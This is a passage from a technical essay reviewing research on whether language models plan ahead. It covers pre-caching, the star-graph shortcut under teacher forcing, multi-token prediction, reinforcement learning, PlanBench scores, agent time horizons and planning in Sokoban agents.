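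$$L=\ell_1(\theta_1)+\ell_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)+\ell_3(\theta_1,\theta_2,\theta_3)$$

All three terms contain $\theta_1$, so gradient descent adjusts $\theta_1$ partly to improve the predictions at positions 2 and 3. A real transformer uses the same parameters $\theta$ everywhere, and its gradient adds up all of these effects. For $n$ positions,

$$\nabla_\theta L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial \theta_i}$$

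The terms with $j=i$ improve the prediction at position $i$, while those with $j>i$ change the information that later positions can get from position $i$. If working out a rhyme at the end of one line would help predict the end of the next, the $j>i$ terms push the network towards doing so early.

This correction applies to the network's internal activity but not to its choice of words. During training, the next word always comes from the text, whichever word the model rated most likely. Suppose the first line of a limerick ends in "Peru" and the model gave "Lisbon" a higher probability. Its loss on "Peru" is higher as a result, but it then continues with a limerick about Peru. It never has to find a rhyme for "Lisbon", so training doesn't penalise it for choosing a word that is hard to rhyme. Orthonormal was right on this point. Reinforcement learning scores text that the model wrote, so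 it can penalise such dead ends. Next-token training can still teach the model to avoid "Lisbon", because poets avoided it, but the model could learn this as a fact about limericks without considering the rhyme.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) measures how much the later terms in the gradient matter. Wu, Morris and Levine use the term "pre-caching" for computation that doesn't help with the next token but will help later. For example, a network is pre-caching if it works out 12 × 4 while reading the question, before it has to write the answer.

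In the alternative, "breadcrumbs" explanation, whatever the network computes to predict the next token happens to be useful later. After "the keys", for instance, a model may represent the subject as plural because this helps it predict that "are" is more likely to come next than "is". If the text continues "to the cabinet", the same information will help predict the verb after "cabinet", even though the network did not compute it for that purpose.

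To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues removed the terms with $j>i$ from the gradient. They call this myopic training. The model can still use its activity at earlier positions, but training never adjusts that activity to help a later prediction. If a myopic model does much worse than an ordinary one, pre-caching must have been important.

They first built an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position $n$, the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch that is either on or off. It has to output

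$$y_n=\begin{cases}x_n & \text{if the switch is off}\\[2pt] \sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{if the switch is on}\end{cases}$$

A network that prepares can compute one sine as each number arrives and add up ten of them when the switch comes on, whereas one that doesn't has to compute all ten at once. The table gives the losses of two-layer transformers, divided by the probability that the switch is on. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

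| Probability that the switch is on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

The myopic models learned very little. Probes on the ordinary models found the sine of the current number after the first layer and the earlier sines only after the second, which is what we would expect if the network prepares. The network prepared even when the switch was on only 1 percent of the time, although about 90 percent of the sines are then never needed, since the chance of ten "off" positions in a row is $0.99^{10}\approx0.90$. Next-token training can therefore teach a model to prepare even if the preparation is rarely used, at least when the task can't be solved any other way.

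Wu and colleagues got a different result on ordinary text. They trained models with 124 million parameters, the smallest GPT-2 size, on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33. Myopic training therefore removed only about 6 percent of the benefit of seeing earlier text, which means that most of that benefit came from breadcrumbs.

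Preparing for later words also only slightly worsened the ordinary model's prediction of the next one. A separate network that used the ordinary model's activity at earlier positions, but only had to predict the next word, had a loss of 3.26, just 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

Pre-caching became more important with scale. In the Pythia family, the gap between ordinary and myopic training widened from 70 million parameters up to 2.8 billion, the largest size tested. But these models started from checkpoints that had already had ordinary training, so the myopic versions had to unlearn any pre-caching. Larger models may have had more to unlearn, which could help explain the wider gap. The short passages also left little room for long plans.

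However, a small gap is not evidence against backward planning. As Hanna and Ameisen note, Wu and colleagues looked for activity that does not help predict the immediate next token. Backward planning does help, because representing "accountant" makes "an" easier to predict, so even a myopic model could learn to do it. The experiment is more informative about plans that a model stores well before using them, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's "rabbit" at the line break.

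### A task in which copying replaces planning

Next-token training normally uses teacher forcing, in which the model always sees the correct earlier tokens and never its own mistakes. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that this can stop a model from learning to plan even when every training example requires a plan.

Their task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph. Several arms lead out from a central node, and the model has to write the path from the centre to the end of one particular arm. Here is a small example with five arms:

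$$12\to7\to31\to50$$
$$12\to44\to3\to18$$
$$12\to26\to90\to61$$
$$12\to5\to72\to38$$
$$12\to81\to19\to66$$

The model receives the 15 arrows in random order, followed by the start, 12, and the goal, 61. The correct answer is 12, 26, 90, 61. The labels change from one graph to the next, so the model can't simply learn that 26 is a good choice.

| Answer so far | Next node | What the model needs to do |
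|---|---|---|
| 12 | 26 | Find out which of five arms leads to 61 |
| 12, 26 | 90 | Copy the node that follows 26 in the list |
| 12, 26, 90 | 61 | Copy the node that follows 90 in the list |

Only the choice of node 26 needs planning. Once teacher forcing has revealed that node, the model can find each later one by looking for an arrow that starts at the current node, which is almost exactly what an induction head does. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer for cues.

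Two GPT-style models and a Mamba model were trained on 200,000 graphs. One of the GPT-style models, GPT-2 large, had already been trained on web text. The models answered the training examples correctly but did no better than guessing on new graphs of the same shape. On graphs with five arms, they found the right path about one time in five. They had learned the cheat, since a model given a random first node nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

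Guessing among five arms gives a loss of about 2.3 bits on the first node, so learning to plan would lower the loss considerably. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the model doesn't learn to do so because the first node alone gives too little guidance. To choose 26, the model has to start at 61, find the node that leads to it, and repeat this until it reaches an arm's first node. If any step goes wrong, the final answer will be no better than a guess, so a nearly correct procedure doesn't lower the loss. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, for example, only one of 100,000 combinations would work.

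The later nodes could have provided that guidance, because they are the intermediate steps of the backward search. Their losses do affect the computation at earlier positions, as the gradient formula shows. But once the model can copy those nodes, their losses and the resulting gradients are close to zero, so the correction to orthonormal's argument doesn't help here.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories. A writer may invent a backstory to resolve a conflict but introduce the conflict first. A model that has already read the conflict and the backstory can predict the resolution by simple deduction, so it may never learn that the writer had to think of the backstory first. They have not tested this conjecture.

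The star-graph failure differs from an older complaint that errors accumulate while a model writes. If a model makes a mistake on 1 percent of tokens, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 tokens is

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx0.87$$

Such a model still predicts each token well when the earlier ones are correct. It may have learned a good plan but failed to carry it out, so a program that checks the model's work and backtracks could help. In the star graph, however, the model goes wrong at the first choice, even with no earlier mistakes, so there is no learned plan for such a program to recover.

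### Testing the diagnosis

Reversing the answer should help if its order is the problem. The model then writes 61, 90, 26, 12, and can find each next node by looking for the only arrow that leads to the node it just wrote. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that even models trained from scratch could learn the reversed task. The network can therefore learn each backward step when the training text shows it, so the difficulty is learning the whole chain at once.

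Researchers have also tried teacherless training, which replaces the part of the answer that the model would normally see with meaningless tokens. The model can't copy from the answer, so it has to work out the whole path from the graph. This often made the task too hard to learn. Frydenlund (2024) reports in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* that it worked in 5 of 15 experiments. Where it helped, the models became accurate on later nodes before earlier ones, as if they were learning to work back from the goal. These successes support the claim that the visible answer was interfering with learning.

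Frydenlund's experiments complicate that claim. He trained a six-layer model to predict only the first node, which leaves nothing to copy. It failed in all 11 trials for every number of arms from two to five, despite two million training graphs. So the cheat harms learning by using up the information in the later nodes, and removing those nodes harms it just as much. Bachmann and Nagarajan ran the same test for the final version of their paper and agreed that the cheat doesn't cause the failure directly.

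The way the graph is written also affects learning. When Frydenlund kept each arm's arrows together instead of shuffling all of them, the model learned the two-arm task in every trial, but it learned the five-arm task in only 9 percent of trials. When he also put the start and goal before the graph, the model succeeded in every trial with up to five arms. Putting the start and goal first didn't help when the arrows were shuffled.

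This shows that a model can learn a version of the task under teacher forcing, but keeping the arms intact makes the task much easier. All the arms have the same length, so the right first node is always the same distance before the goal in the list, and the model can find it without following any arrows. Frydenlund's result is therefore weak evidence that teacher forcing can teach search, and better evidence that following a chain of shuffled arrows is the hard part.

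In a later paper, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) found several ways to make GPT-style models solve the task. He agrees that a learned shortcut absorbs the useful training signal, but he also blames the task itself, which involves only one choice and so gives a model no easier part to master first. Ordinary text contains many easier problems that might serve as steps towards planning. If he is right, a complete failure on star graphs may exaggerate how badly next-token training teaches planning in general.

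### Predicting several tokens at once

Another way to test the diagnosis is to make the model predict further ahead. In 2024, Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues proposed a design in which several output layers, called heads, share one network and predict different future tokens from the same input. With $k$ heads, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{h=1}^{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_h(s_{i+h}\mid s_1,\dots,s_i)$$

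where $n$ is the number of positions, $s_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $p_h$ is the prediction of head $h$ for the token $h$ places ahead. If $k$ is 1, this is ordinary next-token training. In the five-arm example, a model with two heads has to predict both 26 and 90 when it has seen only 12. It can't get 90 by copying the node after 26, because 26 is not in its input yet.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, compared two-token and next-token training on star graphs with two arms of five nodes. With half a million training graphs, the model trained to predict two tokens at a time reached 100 percent accuracy, while the model trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50 percent, the rate for guessing. Both models wrote their answers one token at a time, so the difference came from training.

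This fits the idea that the shortcut is to blame, but predicting further ahead might help for some other reason. Huang and colleagues tested this with graphs that branch at every node before the last. On these graphs, seeing the correct first step doesn't reveal the next one, so the copying shortcut doesn't work. Models trained on next-token prediction began to learn the task, and they improved with more data and larger sizes. That is good evidence that the shortcut caused the complete failure on star graphs. However, models trained to predict several tokens still did better in most settings, especially when data was limited or the models were small, so the shortcut doesn't fully explain why predicting further ahead helps.

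Huang and colleagues suggest that the rest of the advantage comes from a clearer training signal. They analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on a star graph with two arms, where the model has to find the single node between the start and the goal. In the solution it learns, the first layer looks up the goal and the second finds the node that leads to it. Under next-token training, each layer is useful only if the other already works, much like in the small network whose output was a product of several parameters. With two prediction heads, the second head has to predict the goal itself, which trains the first layer to look up the goal even before the second layer works.

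Their proof that training finds this solution covers only the simplified model, but they saw similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer on graphs with five arms. Both settings are small, so these results may not explain what happens in a model trained on web text.

The tests also included two puzzles, Countdown and 3-SAT. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 by writing 3 × 5 + 7. In 3-SAT, it has to make each of several variables true or false so that every condition in a list holds. For example, a condition might be that either A is true, B is false or C is true. In both puzzles, a poor first choice can make a correct answer impossible.

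| Tokens predicted at once | Countdown accuracy | 3-SAT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 69.5% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 63.1% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 82.8% |
| 6 | 63.2% | 82.0% |
| 7 | 64.9% | 87.5% |

The improvement is very large in 3-SAT but slight in Countdown, so how much next-token training hurts performance depends on the task. 3-SAT may offer a shortcut like the one in the star graph, because once the model's input includes most of a correct answer, the remaining variables often have only one value that satisfies the conditions.

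According to Huang and colleagues, Gloeckle's method also improved results on mathematics and code, and DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, was trained with a variant of it. Those results are closer to ordinary use but are weaker evidence of the cause, because a model could get better at code by planning more or simply by learning more from each passage.

### Open-ended answers

Star graphs and most logic puzzles have one correct answer, but Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, studied tasks with many good answers. Their motivating example is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer has to think of it before choosing "shoes" and "spies".

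One of their artificial tasks copies this structure. A hidden graph links each of several parents to its children, and a valid answer names two children followed by the parent they share. Because the parent comes last, the model has to choose one before it writes the first child. If the parent came first, the model could pick any parent and then any two of its children. They measured the share of a model's answers that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data.

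Teacherless training of a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters raised this score on all four tasks, and the model repeated fewer training examples. This supports the view that next-token training is a poor way to learn choices that depend on a later token. It also shows that the problem can arise when the later token is only two places ahead, much closer than in the star graph.

But the failure is less severe. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that models trained to predict the next token do learn these tasks, only less well from the same amount of data. This looks more like a delay, which the 2020 conjecture predicts, than a barrier. Reversing the text does not always help, however, because some of their tasks require several choices to fit together at once, and no order of writing them down makes next-token learning easy.

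### Rare occasions, separate mechanisms and hard searches

Planning may also come late because ordinary text seldom calls for it. Few words require the model to work out a particular later word before it can predict them. If models first learn the skills that most reduce the average loss per token, planning should come late even without a harmful shortcut. The star-graph task can't test this explanation, because every example in it requires a plan.

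The small benefit of pre-caching in GPT-2 fits this explanation. The larger gap in the bigger Pythia models also fits if those models had already learned the common skills and had capacity left for rarer ones. The Qwen-3 results are consistent with it too, since the planned noun mattered mainly for the rarer "an". Hanna and Ameisen deliberately chose tasks that were probably common in the models' training data. Planning for less common cases may require even larger models.

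Rarity would matter less if one mechanism could handle every kind of planning. Suppose there are a hundred kinds, and each would reduce the loss by 0.0001 bits per token. A single mechanism for all of them would reduce it by 0.01 bits, as much as subject-verb agreement in the earlier invented example. But if each kind needs its own mechanism, the model has to learn a hundred of them, each of which reduces the loss by only a hundredth as much. Qwen-3's success with "an" but not with rhymes suggests that its planning mechanisms are at least partly separate. A better test would be to train a model heavily on one kind of planning and see whether it then learned another kind faster.

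Search may also be hard for transformers to learn whatever the training objective, as Abulhair Saparov and colleagues argued in 2024. Frydenlund's experiment with only the first node supports this, since the model failed without any later nodes to copy. So does Bachmann and Nagarajan's finding that teacherless training was too hard in most of their experiments. But the same kind of network can solve small star graphs after training on several tokens at once, so it has enough layers to hold the solution for graphs of that size, and the difficulty is in learning it. This counts against nostalgebraist's claim that search hardly fits in a transformer, though the claim might still hold for problems that need many more steps.

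These effects probably combine to delay planning. In ordinary text, planning reduces the training loss only slightly because it is rarely needed, and a chain of several steps reduces it little until the whole chain works. Teacher forcing makes this worse wherever the model can copy from the visible text what it would otherwise have to plan.

The training text can make up for some of this. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical work by others, which found that models can learn otherwise unlearnable tasks if the text gives the intermediate steps before the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-graph examples omit those steps. If each example listed the path backwards from 61 before giving the answer, the model could learn every step by copying, including the choice of 26.

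## Planning in written reasoning and in agents

If a model writes the star-graph path backwards from the goal before it answers, choosing the first node takes no planning. Written reasoning can also remove the need for planning in many other problems, because each intermediate step the model writes before its answer becomes part of its input.

A network computes each token in a fixed number of layers, but writing lets it spread a long calculation over thousands of tokens. Writing also lets the model abandon a bad start, so Nostalgebraist's objection that GPT can't reject a bad argument matters much less when the model can draft before answering. For example, a model that has ended the first line of a limerick with "Lisbon" can try some rhymes, find that none work and start again with "Peru". It discovers the problem before committing to an answer, even though it didn't foresee it.

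A commenter on orthonormal's 2020 post had already got better results from GPT-3 by having it draft and plan in text, so some of what looked like a missing ability may have come from how people used the model. Drafting doesn't completely replace latent planning, because the model still has to detect when a draft has failed and choose something worth trying next. A model may also write a plan that doesn't affect its answer. To test this, a researcher would have to change the plan and see whether the answer changes.

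### Training on the model's own answers

Teacher forcing protects a model from the results of its own bad choices, and reinforcement learning removes that protection. In one common method, the model writes $G$ answers to the same prompt $x$. If answer $g$ consists of the tokens $y^{(g)}_1, y^{(g)}_2,\dots$ and gets the score $R_g$, training moves the parameters roughly in the direction

$$\sum_{g=1}^{G}(R_g-\bar R)\sum_i\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta\big(y^{(g)}_i\mid x,\,y^{(g)}_1,\dots,y^{(g)}_{i-1}\big)$$

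where $\bar R$ is the average score. Suppose a model writes eight limericks. Four begin with a line ending in "Peru", and three of these rhyme properly and score 1. The other four end the line with "Lisbon", and all score 0. The average is 0.375, so the "Peru" limericks contribute 3 × 0.625 − 0.375 = 1.5 in total, and the "Lisbon" ones contribute −1.5. Training makes "Peru" more likely because of what happened several lines later, which is the feedback orthonormal thought next-token training lacked.

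But this feedback is crude because every token in an answer gets the same credit or blame, so training needs many answers to identify which choices mattered. If all eight limericks fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. With a pass-or-fail score, reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen planning only if the model already succeeds sometimes.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

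Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. To find out, they often give the base model, the version before reinforcement learning, $k$ attempts at a problem and count it as solved if any attempt is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving it is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a probability of $p=0.05$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 5 percent with one attempt and 96 percent with 64. A model that nearly always fails on its first attempt may therefore have the ability but seldom use it.

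In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when given few attempts at each problem, but the base models did as well or better when given many. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found something similar on a small scale. After reinforcement learning, a model solved 29 school maths problems that its base model got wrong when always choosing the most probable token. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 varied attempts at each. With that many attempts, it may have reached some of the correct answers by luck, despite faulty reasoning.

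Other studies avoid this problem by getting good results from a single attempt. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) changed only how a program selects text from the base model's probabilities and matched reinforcement learning on tests of mathematics, programming and science. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), fixing the first two tokens of the response brought a base model close to its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3, a cue as simple as "Alright" recovered much of the gain. Two tokens can't contain a method for solving the problem, so the base model must already have had one. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), base models also backtrack and check their work. Venhoff and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mainly learn when to use such behaviour.

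*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides the best evidence for a new ability. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed every problem in one family of artificial puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved them all. Longer training can also improve accuracy on ordinary problems. In the study with the 29 maths problems, 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30 to 41 percent under lenient marking, so better formatting probably doesn't explain the gain.

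*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning extended what a model could do only when earlier training had covered the task lightly and the practice problems were hard but not out of reach. On well-covered tasks, the base model could already find the answers with enough attempts. This fits the training rule, which provides no learning signal when every attempt at a problem gets the same score.

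Most of these experiments use mathematics, code or artificial puzzles, so applying their results to planning takes some guesswork. They suggest that next-token training leaves models with more ability to plan in writing than their first answers reveal, and that reinforcement learning mostly makes models use that ability. In some cases, reinforcement learning probably adds new methods as well.

### Stacking blocks under other names

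*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) introduced a set of planning tests because common-sense tasks make it hard to tell whether a model is planning or recalling. In the best-known test, Blocksworld, the model must give a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. It can move only one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it.

For example, suppose C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is a stack with A on B and B on C. The right plan is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. Putting A on B as soon as C is out of the way achieves half of the goal, but B then can't be moved onto C because A is on top of it.

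Mystery Blocksworld has the same problems as Blocksworld, but with the names disguised. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses a version in which "stack" becomes "act3". This doesn't affect a conventional planning program, but it will affect a model that relies on familiar descriptions of blocks.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested models on 600 problems of each kind, with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. The two o1 models were OpenAI's first to reason at length before answering. These scores are from prompts without a worked example:

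| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-mini | 57% | 19% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |

A worked example raised GPT-4's score on the disguised problems to only 4.3 percent. Given a key for translating the disguised names back, it still solved only 10 percent. It solved a third of the ordinary problems, so it apparently couldn't combine translation with planning.

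The improvement with o1-preview was large but had clear limits. With completely random names, its score fell to 37 percent. On ordinary Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps, it scored 24 percent. Given 100 problems that had been altered to make them impossible, it identified only 27 as impossible and wrote out a full plan for 54. It cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4, while a conventional planner solved all the standard problems in about a quarter of a second each.

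*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most recent PlanBench scores, including 97 percent on Mystery Blocksworld for Gemini 3 Flash but only 33 percent for GPT-5.4. Across four PlanBench tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged 28 percent and the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77 percent, so something other than planning ability, such as the settings, may have held GPT-5.4 back. Each run used only 50 problems, and GPT-5-mini judged the answers, which is less reliable than checking each plan with a program.

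### Larger problems, and how models solve them

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, provide better evidence. They generated 360 new problems in eight areas, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and checked every plan with a program. The models had no tools, so they had to work in text. The table gives the number of problems solved:

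| | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

In four of the eight areas, Gemini's written reasoning showed that it recognised the original puzzle behind the random names, which could have let it recall a known method. But in the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems than with ordinary names, so recognition doesn't explain most of its success.

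Corrêa and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 does much better than GPT-4.1 because of its training for reasoning. That seems likely, but GPT-5 also writes much more before it answers, and other parts of its training differ too. The comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the extra writing.

These results are also weaker evidence of lookahead than the length of the plans suggests. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This method always works, and it avoids the trap in the three-block example without any need to foresee it.

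Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, therefore measured whether models find the shortest plan. They note that Blocksworld resembles the star graph, with the table as the centre and each stack as an arm. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for problems with over 100 goal blocks, the blocks that must end up in the new stack. In most of their problems, each old stack contained at most one goal block, and the length of the shortest plan was

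$$C=\sum_b 2\,d(b)+2(m-1)$$

where $d(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of goal block $b$, and $m$ is the number of goal blocks. With three goal blocks under four, two and one others, the shortest plan takes 18 actions. A model can find it by uncovering one goal block at a time, without comparing alternatives.

When each stack contained two goal blocks, this simple method no longer gave the shortest plan. Gemini still solved about 58 percent of the problems, but the share it solved with the shortest plan fell from 21 to 10 percent. (The 21 percent seems to conflict with the paper's statement that Gemini's successful plans on the simpler problems were always the shortest.) The drop suggests that Gemini had learned a good procedure for one kind of problem more than a general way to search.

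Written reasoning seems to help more with following a plan than with judging what is possible. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 11 open models eight types of planning question and found that two separate abilities best explained the scores. In their statistical model, the chance of a correct answer is

$$p=\sigma(\theta_1-b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2-b_2)$$

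where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the model's two abilities, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the question's demands on them, and $\sigma$ turns each difference into a probability. Because the probabilities multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90 percent chance on one part and 20 percent on the other answers correctly only 18 percent of the time.

Larger size and written reasoning made models better at judging whether an action is allowed and what it leads to. They hardly helped models judge whether a situation can be reached at all or what every successful plan must pass through. When models were given files for recording dead ends, eight could use them properly, but seven of those eight became no more accurate overall. These results fit o1-preview's trouble with impossible problems, since following one plan to its end can't establish that every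 other plan fails. But the largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, so leading models may not have the same weakness.

### Why long tasks don't prove lookahead

An agent is a model that acts in a loop, for example by running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that an agent completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. METR later estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

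An agent can finish a long task without looking far ahead, because it can find and fix its mistakes. If a task has 100 steps and each attempt at a step succeeds 90 percent of the time, an agent that gets one attempt at each step will finish about once in 38,000 runs. If the agent can tell when a step has failed and make up to three attempts at it, it will finish about 90 percent of the time, even if it looks no further ahead than before.

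The number of steps in a task is a poor guide to how much planning it requires. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) notes that long plans for moving balls between rooms repeat a simple pattern, while short Blocksworld plans can involve goals that interfere with each other. Lookahead matters most when an early mistake is hard to undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, and the length of a task doesn't show whether the agent can recover from a mistake by trying again.

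### Stories with prepared endings

The 2020 forecast that GPT-4 would probably bring a story to a satisfying end is still hard to judge. Recent evidence on long plots is thin and mostly unfavourable. *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation* (2026) reports that models often fail to deliver what a story has foreshadowed. If chapter two draws attention to a locked drawer, the model may never return to it, even though each sentence follows naturally from the last. Common tests of story writing can miss this because they mainly check coherence within short passages.

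The paper studies the problem using pairs of hints and later payoffs from BookSum, a set of summaries of long literary works. Summaries leave out most of a book, so they can't show how well a model would handle a complete novel. The paper also proposes a method for improving payoffs.

A model can also make an earlier detail in a story significant without having planned to, for example by looking back at a drawer it mentioned and inventing something to put in it. To plan ahead in writing, it could outline the ending first. Researchers could test whether the outline affects the opening chapters by giving the model two outlines that differ only in their endings and asking readers to match the chapters to the outlines. If readers did better than chance, the planned ending would have shaped the beginning.

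## Must causal modelling come before planning?

To plan the opening of a story around its ending, a writer needs some idea of what the opening will lead to. Orthonormal gave much the same reason in 2020 for expecting causal modelling to come first. His remark was brief, but we can expand it into an argument with three premises:

1. Planning requires a model of what one's choices lead to.
2. Having such a model is causal modelling.
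3. A system learns what an ability requires before it learns the ability itself.

If all three premises are true, causal modelling comes before planning, but only in the sense that a system has some causal modelling before it can plan at all. The premises don't support Orthonormal's claim that a system becomes good at causal modelling before it becomes good at planning. Poker requires some arithmetic, for example, but a player can become excellent at poker and stay mediocre at arithmetic.

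His conclusion also depends on assuming that good planning requires good causal modelling. Long plans give some reason to believe this. If a planner's errors are independent, it needs about 98 percent accuracy on each step to predict the effects of all ten steps of a plan correctly 80 percent of the time. A planner that can check the result of each step and revise its plan needs less accuracy.

### Acting well from habit

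A commuter can take the best route home every day without thinking about where each turn leads. Similarly, a language model might end the first line of a limerick with "Peru" only because poets often do. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks went much further, arguing that all intelligent behaviour could come from systems that respond directly to the world without an internal model of it.

Whether such cases refute the first premise depends on what counts as planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. The first premise is then true by definition, and the commuter isn't planning. Habit still matters for the order, because a purely behavioural test can't always distinguish habit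 from planning. A language model that has memorised enough good openings could pass such a test before it can model consequences at all.

### Planning in Sokoban agents

A better candidate for a counterexample is an agent that plans without being given a model of its environment. Bush and colleagues studied one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

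The agent learned by model-free reinforcement learning. This makes actions that lead to success more probable, but it doesn't give the agent a simulator of the game or train it to build one. The network's activity is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square that the network updates several times before each move.

Bush and colleagues trained probes on the agent's internal activity at each square to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto that square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, and their predictions, when plotted on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. If an obvious route was blocked, the agent often replaced it with a longer one before moving.

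To check that the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They then changed the agent's internal activity to represent the player never using the short route and starting along the long one. Depending on the layer changed, the player took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of levels, compared with about 30 percent after random changes of similar size. When the aim was to send a box along the long route, the intervention worked 56 to 81 percent of the time.

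So the agent plans, and on their definition it must be predicting consequences somehow. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found part of how this works in the weights of a closely related network. Some of that network's units represent a push in a particular direction at a particular square. The connections between them extend a route by one square in that direction, to where the box would end up. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and removes it.

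These connections contain part of a model of how the game works, including the rules that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right and that a box can't enter a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these as components of a model and don't claim to have found a complete one. The agent is still a poor counterexample to the first premise, because it lacks only a separate, explicit model.

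It is a more serious problem for the third premise. Bush and colleagues tested a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better their probes could read the agent's plans, the more extra levels it solved when it had five turns to compute before moving. The plans and the ability to benefit from thinking time therefore developed together. A representation of where a box will go is both part of the plan and a prediction of the plan's effect, so these checkpoints give no evidence of a period when the agent could predict consequences but not plan.

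### What an agent must know to reach many goals

An older argument for the first premise is Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970. People often summarise it as saying that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the theorem is much weaker than that. It shows only that one of the best controllers always responds in the same way to the same state. A controller that does the same thing in every state also fits that description.

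Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result in *General agents contain world models*. They consider an agent in an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules. The agent can see the whole current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Each goal it receives is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

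Let $P$ be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Someone who knows only how the agent would act for each goal can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

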